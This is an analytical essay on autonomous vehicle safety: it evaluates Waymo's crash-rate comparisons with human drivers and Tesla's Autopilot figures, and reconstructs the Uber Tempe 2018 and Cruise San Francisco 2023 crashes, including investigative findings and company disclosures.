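| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

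The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo's published rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even the lower figure is a large improvement. The count may still rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the police report before publishing.

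Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths and says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. This is consistent with the 95% result, because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. At the national rate of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a human-driven fleet would have had fewer than five over Waymo's distance, compared with 58 in the combined category. Chance could easily produce a count of one or two where five were expected, but it would not explain a count far below 58 where 58 were expected.

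### The insurance institute's count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, which car insurers fund, removed the Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported, instead of raising the human figures to cover unreported crashes.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with Level 4 vehicles. Many were duplicates or updates, so there were only 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, the automation was off, or there had been no real crash, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car. They dropped two more because the descriptions were unusable, which left 736.

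All three researchers then helped judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried costly sensors and a company's name. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene normally did not. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes.

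| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

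The Austin result is too imprecise to be of much use, since two crashes over that distance are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. For all four cities together, the 95% interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes than human drivers. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city, in case Waymo drove mostly where everyone crashes less, still gives a reduction of 67%.

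The choice of which crashes to keep matters more. If the researchers had kept only the definite cases, Waymo would have had 25 crashes and a rate 88% below the human one. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal records and found them in 68% of the definite cases, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the crashes they had ruled out. They took this as a sign that they had counted too many crashes. But those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they kept, so the check doesn't show that their count favoured human drivers. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would leave its rate about 64% below the human one.

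In San Francisco, how far Waymo's injury rate falls below that of human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 vehicles per million miles, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo's current injury rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues'.

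Empty cars also improve the results in both comparisons. Of the 64 Waymos, 31 had nobody inside who could be injured. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* attributes about 42% of the gap in injury risk per crash between driverless and human-driven vehicles to this difference in occupancy. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

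Teoh and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep doing this work by hand as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to collect miles by month and place, mark one definitive record for each crash, and use the same injury scale as the police. Companies can black out the entire description of a crash. The field for the driver is also unreliable, because Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies.

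### Tesla's figures for driver assistance

Tesla's best-known safety figures concern driver assistance, so they measure the driver and the software together. For years the company published the average distance its cars travelled per crash with Autopilot engaged, next to a much shorter average for all US vehicles. The two averages were not directly comparable, because Tesla counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the US figure covered crashes reported to the police. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and people used Autopilot mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

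Differences in road type alone can make a driver assistance system look much safer than it is. Suppose that drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles on other roads, whether the system is on or off. If motorways account for 90% of the miles with the system on and 30% of the miles with it off, the crash rate is 1.2 per million miles with it on and 2.4 with it off, so the system appears to halve the crash rate even though it has no effect.

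The remedy is to compare assisted and unassisted driving on the same kind of road, or to reweight one side to match the other's mix of roads and, similarly, drivers' ages. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's figures for both, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. Tesla's quarterly figures did not include the mix of roads and drivers, so he had to estimate it from other studies. His result is therefore better evidence that the raw comparison is misleading than it is of Autopilot's true effect.

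No such correction can account for drivers choosing when to use the system. They may turn it on in light traffic and take over when the road gets difficult, so that the dangerous miles are counted as unassisted driving. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over on difficult roads. Tesla's figures for Autopilot and Waymo's for driverless cars therefore should not be ranked together, even after careful adjustment.

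### Reading the reports one by one

A rate that counts every crash, whoever caused it, cannot show how often the automated car made a mistake. To find that out, someone has to read the reports. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI did so for 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* sorts them by who hit whom:

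| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo, or crossed its path | 12 |
| Nobody touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light and probably could not have avoided being hit. An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes from February to August 2025 and found that other drivers were mostly or wholly to blame for 37 of them. Teoh and colleagues used three readers instead of one and reached a similar result. They judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in five of the 64 driverless crashes and possibly in five more.

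These readers assign responsibility roughly as an insurer would, based on which vehicle was moving, which had right of way and which struck the other. That works for a car waiting at a red light, but less well when the automated car stops without good reason, because they blame the driver behind for hitting it. In one of the 78 crashes, a Waymo stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Another Waymo was standing in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the newsletter that one could ask whether stopping there was lawful, or whether a taxi would have stopped there too.

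The reviews also depend on descriptions that the companies write. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives one measure of how much this matters by comparing a language model's reading of the descriptions with the damage locations recorded elsewhere in the same reports. The model was told to identify the striking vehicle by the point of contact alone. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated vehicle was the striking one, but the model agreed in only seven of them. A human reader might do better, but would have to work from the same text.

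The bias is not large enough to overturn the main finding. When the more severe rear-end crashes are classified by recorded damage instead of the descriptions, automated vehicles still struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Companies fill in the damage fields too, but the location of damage leaves less room for interpretation than a written description.

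Sometimes there is a second account of a crash besides the company's. In November 2025 a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted it. Waymo said he had opened the door and got out while the car was travelling at 35 miles per hour. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a police report in which an officer overheard him saying that the car had told him to get out. The two accounts suggest quite different faults, and someone who read only the company's report would not know that they differ.

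Another of the four unclear cases is the January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, which is the one in KQED's headline. Waymo says its car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit the child, and that a person could not have braked as fast. Understanding AI asks whether the car should already have been going more slowly, since children were arriving at the school. The NTSB is investigating.

Other companies' reports are harder to review. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but the company blacks out nearly everything important in its reports, including what happened.

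### Deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymos

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of Level 4 vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. They assumed none had gone unreported, because a death would have made the news. At least three people have died since then in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo.

| Date and place | Who died | The Waymo | The other vehicles |
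|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2025, San Francisco | A man aged 27 | Empty, stopped at a red light | A Tesla hit the stopped traffic at about 95 miles per hour |
| 14 September 2025, Tempe | A motorcyclist | Empty, slowing for a right turn | The motorcycle hit the Waymo from behind, then a car hit the rider and drove off |
| 7 August 2026, Dallas | A pedestrian | Empty, had slowed down | An SUV hit the man and threw him towards the Waymo |

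The details of the San Francisco crash, including the arrest of the Tesla's driver for vehicular manslaughter, come from Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for robots. Waymo's own data imply two crashes with a serious injury or death in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so the first two deaths in the table are probably among the three crashes behind the 95% figure.

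Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the federal report on the Tempe crash. According to that report, the Waymo was slowing with its indicator on to let a pedestrian cross a driveway when the motorcycle struck its rear left corner. Boing Boing (2025) repeats a matching account from local news, but that account came from a Waymo spokesperson and Waymo also wrote the federal report, so the two count as one source. The police search for the driver who fled independently supports the last part of the account.

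Accounts of the Dallas crash differ on where the man was thrown. Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, and CBS News (2026), in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, report that he was thrown against the Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, writes that he was thrown into its path. The difference matters because no driver could have prevented the contact if he flew into the side of the car, but if he landed in front of it, the outcome depended on how far away the car was and how hard it braked.

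"Involved" means only that the car was part of the collision. It leaves open whether the software made a mistake, whether a better driver would have avoided the contact, and whether the contact made the injuries worse. Headline writers often guess. After a crash in Los Angeles in July 2026, the local site MyNewsLA ran the headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026). According to Waymo's federal report, summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the seriously injured person was a pedestrian, whom another car had hit before it crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the Waymo.

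Leaving the three deaths out of Waymo's record because other drivers caused them would be fair only if the benchmark also left out every human driver who was hit while waiting at a red light. Nobody has a reliable count of those drivers, so the standard comparison includes every crash for both Waymo and human drivers, regardless of fault.

On that basis, Waymo had two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' local data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about six over Waymo's distance, and the chance of two or fewer would be 6%. At the national rate, that chance would be 16%.

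Two fatal crashes against six is a reduction of about two-thirds, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes to about 20% more. Waymo's cars may be far safer than human drivers at avoiding deaths, and their record on serious injuries makes this likely, but the fatal crashes alone do not establish it.

### Faults that an average can hide

Waymo calculates its rates from all its driverless miles since 2020, which cover many versions of its software. Recent versions have the most weight because the fleet has grown fast. It drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the miles into smaller portions would weaken the statistics, and researchers who study other safety technology often pool different makers' systems for the same reason. But a pooled rate rises slowly when a new version is worse.

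Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 20 million miles before anyone noticed. It would have about 27 injury crashes instead of 13, which should worry anyone looking at that release alone. But Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

Federal reports list the software version. Waymo's report on the Santa Monica crash, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces, lists Version 10 of its fifth-generation system, and another report from June lists Version 11. Outsiders can count crashes at least by these broad version numbers, but they can't calculate a crash rate for each version because Waymo publishes its miles by place, not by version.

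Averaging over types of crash has a similar effect. Human drivers would have had about 404 vehicles in injury crashes at intersections over Waymo's distance, and Waymo had 15, a reduction of 96%. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. These collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Most of this is to be expected from a car that rarely causes a crash but can't stop others from running into it. But unnecessary braking would also add to these collisions, and the total doesn't show by how much.

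Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The interval for the second figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. So there is no evidence that the way Waymos drive makes other cars more likely to hit them from behind overall, but it could still do so in a particular situation.

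The rate leaves out some faults. On a wet day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

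Waymo reported this crash to NHTSA, and it is one of two in Understanding AI's review in which nothing touched the Waymo. The comparison with human drivers covers only crashes on surface streets in which something hits the Waymo, so it excludes this one. Requiring contact is reasonable, since police records do not list untouched vehicles either. But stopping in a dangerous place tends to cause crashes between other vehicles, so this requirement removes some of the evidence of that fault.

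Other faults enter the rate but are too rare to change it much. In May 2025 the front left wheel came off a Waymo while it was driving in Austin, and the passenger had a minor injury. Understanding AI considered this the crash most clearly attributable to Waymo among the 45 in its earlier review. In the published figures it is one of about 180 injury crashes, and counts the same as a gentle rear-end collision at a red light that left someone with a sore neck. An engineer would check whether other wheels were loose, whatever the fleet's average crash rate. Waymo has recalled its software over specific faults even while its overall crash rates stayed well below those of human drivers.

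## Reconstructing a single crash: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

To explain a single crash, investigators work backwards from the impact. They build a timeline from the car's logs, video, phone records and marks on the road, then rule out explanations that the evidence does not support, such as a worn brake or a tired driver. For each remaining factor, they ask whether the crash would still have happened without it, and test the answer in a simulation or on a track if they can. Then they ask why the company built and ran the system that way. They can establish most of the timeline from measurements, but the later steps depend increasingly on judgement.

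The NTSB took all these steps after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. One death in about 3 million miles was not enough to show whether Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, but the investigators still identified several design faults.

### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which used laser, radar and camera sensors. At 9.58 pm the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

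| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her to be | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
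| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions and tracked the object as new. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds, but the software repeatedly discarded the earlier positions that showed she was crossing.

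Uber's system also never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have expected her to cross where she did, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was in the way of that route too, and the software classed the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that needed braking harder than 0.71 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity) or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software then held back its braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision afterwards, the car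 would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The one-second delay before braking, though the most striking fault, probably mattered less than the software's earlier confusion, which lasted 4.4 seconds from first detecting the pedestrian to recognising the danger. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the emergency began. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 87 feet at Uber's braking limit and about 68 feet at the 0.92 g that police measured as possible on that road, so instant full braking might just have stopped the car in time. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach even 0.71 g. If it had started braking at once within those limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35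 mph instead of 39.

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her record events, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone.

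The car's video was less reliable evidence. Investigators who returned at the same hour found the road much better lit than the video showed. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but a police officer driving the same Volvo could see a colleague in similar dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test overstates how far away a driver would have seen Herzberg, but the distance is still far longer than the video suggests.

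### Ruling factors out and changing one at a time

The NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, experience and training, fatigue, alcohol and drugs, the mechanical condition of the car, and the emergency response. The evidence for ruling these out was uneven. Investigators inspected the brakes, tyres and suspension themselves, but nobody tested the operator's blood. A police specialist had examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

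The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and they calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This figure is cautious because it appears to subtract the two seconds a stop takes from the time left, although a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. Based on the recorded distance of 243 feet, the operator had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

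Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with them on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing. The car would have missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked by itself at 1.4 seconds.

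Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, so the crash speed was at the edge of the system's range. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

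Uber and Volvo had a technical reason for switching the system off. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which command should take priority. By December 2018, both systems could run together.

Uber also replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This supports the diagnosis that the prediction faults mattered most. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe, because Uber's engineers knew the details of this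 crash when they revised the software. A better test would use many crossings they had not studied and count how often the car braked unnecessarily. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped holding back the car's braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### From the software to the company

None of these tests explains why Uber put the car on a public road with so few safeguards against its mistakes. The company's automated driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for managing safety.

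In autumn 2017 Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The new tablet had made it easier to record events during a drive, and smaller crews let the company run more cars. The change also removed a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or noticed that the operator was watching her phone. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

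Uber's driving record played only a small part in the NTSB's investigation. Its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if every run was a full lap. The NTSB cited the number of runs in arguing that Uber should have anticipated people crossing outside crosswalks, whom its operators said they routinely encountered. It did not calculate a failure rate or mention one in its 19 findings.

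The report also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents that happened while the software was driving. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, which is also how most of the crashes in Waymo's later record happened. In two, a passer-by damaged the car while it was stationary. In the other two, the Uber car struck a bent bollard and a parked car, the latter after the operator had swerved away from oncoming traffic. Because operators could step in, this record could not show whether the software could cope with a person crossing the road, though it might have reassured someone looking only for collisions that the software had caused.

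### Why the operator came first

The NTSB identified only the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

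The what-if tests do not justify this order. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so would the revised software, and Volvo's brakes might well have too. The Tempe crash therefore had several root causes.

The better explanation is that the NTSB expected experimental software to make mistakes during testing and thought safety depended on the measures meant to catch them. The operator was the last of these measures, and she broke a rule she had learned in training. This view is partly reasonable, because no company could test software on a road if it first had to rule out every mistake.

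But the same reasoning applies to the operator. The NTSB found that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If her lapse was as predictable as the software's, it shouldn't be ranked first among the causes just because she was the last safeguard. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

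The choice of a main cause matters because each one suggests a different remedy:

| Where the explanation stops | Cause | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The last six seconds | The operator was looking at her phone | Discipline, prosecution or closer monitoring of operators |
| The software | It lost her earlier positions and did not expect her to cross | New prediction software |
| The backup measures | Uber had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's braking | Restore both |
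| The company | Nobody had the job of assessing the risks of testing | A safety department and a formal system for managing risk |
| The authorities | Arizona did not review test plans, and federal safety reports were voluntary | Compulsory plans that officials assess before testing |

The evidence gives no reason to stop at one row rather than another. An agency whose job is to prevent further crashes has good reason to continue to the last row, where a remedy would also reach other companies. The NTSB did so in its six recommendations, none of which was directed at operators. It asked Uber to finish setting up its safety management system, and Arizona to require applications for testing and appoint experts to evaluate them. It also asked the association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same as Arizona.

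The other two recommendations asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving systems on public roads, and to evaluate whether each assessment included adequate safeguards, including checks on operators' attention. The assessments were voluntary at the time. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

NHTSA did not have to follow these recommendations. The binding rule it introduced in 2021, the Standing General Order, covers crashes only after they happen, whereas a self-assessment would have come before testing. If someone at NHTSA had examined Uber's plan, they could have questioned the single operator and the disabled brakes before the crash that killed Herzberg.

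### San Francisco: two collisions and a pull-over

In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She was gravely injured but survived. The car had no passenger and no operator whose attention could be at issue. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from two reviews that Cruise had commissioned.

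The pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car's software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the car accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph while she walked across. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan in that lane hit her at about 22 mph without braking first, and its driver later fled.

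The impact carried her into the path of the Cruise car. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, when it was about 21 feet away and travelling at 18 mph. The engineering review found that the car would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. This is plausible, since stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of only a little over 0.5 g, plus a small allowance for the brakes to respond. But the software had stopped tracking her reliably after the Nissan hit her. It sent a braking command only a quarter of a second before the car struck her, and the car had barely slowed.

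The front wheel ran over her and the car stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again. Cruise had programmed its cars either to pull over after a collision, which they did in many cases to clear the road, or to stay where they were. The front of this car had hit her, but it recorded an impact on its side and began to pull over. The consultancy Exponent identified three errors behind this response (Carrier Management, 2024): the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had struck her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

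The car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made one wheel spin, and the software treated the spin as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet to reach a place to stop. The car's left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify them. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over.

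The Nissan driver caused the first impact and made the second one possible, so it would be misleading to say only that a driverless car ran a woman over. But the driver's actions do not explain why the Cruise car then dragged her. It had already stopped, and staying still would have been safer.

### The reviews Cruise commissioned

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told the authorities and the press, and Exponent to find the technical root cause. In January 2024, Cruise filed the law firm's report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview any of the officials who said Cruise had kept the dragging from them.

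According to the report, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told of the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff planned to play the full video without commentary. Connection problems disrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. The firm that wrote the report blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive its regulators.

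Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report barely covers the two companies' dealings with each other. He concludes that Cruise misled the public, and that this became intentional at some point. He also criticises the redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car, and notes that Exponent is known for working for defendants.

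None of this makes the technical timeline false. Much of it is damaging to Cruise, and a company protecting itself had little reason to invent a camera view of a woman's legs under its car. The greater risk is in what the reviews omit and in the judgments in them about what they include.

Koopman makes the second complaint in detail. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but he takes this to mean only that the parts worked as built, and he argues that the design was inadequate. Exponent credits the car with a machine's precise prediction when it accelerates towards a person in its lane, excuses it for losing track of her because the situation was too unusual to expect, and compares its late braking with that of a human driver who could not have reacted in time. A car judged by a different standard at each step can pass them all without meeting any one standard throughout.

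Koopman also argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving after a collision. Cruise had faced public criticism when its stalled cars blocked traffic, and he suggests that this may have encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly. This organisational cause is plausible, but he has no evidence for it from inside the company. Both commissioned reviews excluded Cruise's safety engineering practices. So the published explanation of the San Francisco crash, unlike that of the Tempe crash, is largely limited to the software.

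### Hindsight and dependence on company records

People who know how a crash ended tend to think its warning signs were clearer than they were. Relying on evidence from before the crash helps guard against this. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software could not predict that such people would cross. Anyone who compared the training with the software could have found that gap before Herzberg died.

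San Francisco is a harder case. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an event. They have a point if the hazard is defined as a second car hitting a pedestrian and throwing her into the taxi's lane, but a person ending up under the taxi after a collision is an obvious thing to check for. Almost any crash seems less foreseeable the more specifically it is described.

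A fair description is one that engineers could have turned into a test beforehand. "The car must not move after a collision until it has established that nobody is underneath" meets that standard, and engineers could have tested it without foreseeing the Nissan. The late braking is harder to describe this way. Engineers could have tested how the car responds when someone suddenly enters its lane, but how quickly it should have recognised this particular movement is a matter of judgement.

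**Who holds the evidence.** Outsiders need a company's logs to reconstruct what its automated driving system detected, and usually need its engineers to interpret them. The NTSB group that examined Uber's software had three members: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's automated driving division and a Volvo director. This arrangement gives investigators expertise they would otherwise lack, but it also gives the companies a place in the inquiry. The investigators found that Uber's speed data agreed with data from the Volvo's separate recorders. But those recorders could not confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so that part of the timeline rests on Uber's data.

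In the Cruise case, even the direction in which the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her is blacked out, although it affects whether the software should have expected her to return to the Cruise vehicle's lane. Koopman had no data of his own, and his critique relies on the reviews he distrusts. He recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. Admissions against the company's interest are therefore stronger evidence than its excuses, but they do not supply the missing information.

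### How often it could happen again

Even a perfect reconstruction of one crash cannot show how often the same fault will cause another. The Tempe investigation showed that every Uber car running that software would discard a person's earlier positions in the same way. It did not establish how many people the cars had misread on those 50,000 runs, or how often an operator had stepped in. To find out, someone would have to search the fleet's logs for similar encounters and replay them through the software.

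The day after the San Francisco crash, before the recall, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. According to the law firm's report, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another senior manager decided that the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. Cruise then spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and running simulations. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California had suspended its permits.

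Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, gives the mechanism and the result of that review. The collision-detection software could wrongly make a car pull over, for example after the car hit a pedestrian lying low in its path. All 950 units of the driverless system had the fault. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

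The range is wide and the filing does not show the calculation, but the estimate is compatible with what had happened. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5, and the chance of at least one was between 5% and 39%. The crash helped prompt the estimate, so this agreement is only a weak check.

Vogt was right that the event was rare per mile. Over the next million miles, the chance of another would have been between 1% and 10%. But Cruise was planning to expand. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and the same fault would be expected to cause between one and ten such collisions over that distance. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers over the same distance is about 21 vehicles in crashes with a serious injury or death. The categories differ because Cruise counted collisions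 with a *risk* of serious injury, but this one fault could have cancelled out a substantial part of any safety advantage over human drivers.

The defect also took little effort to fix compared with the harm it could cause. Cruise developed a software update and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary after the October collision. A company can justify a repair like that without a precise failure rate. An estimate of the rate is more useful for deciding how urgent the repair is and whether the cars can keep driving in the meantime.

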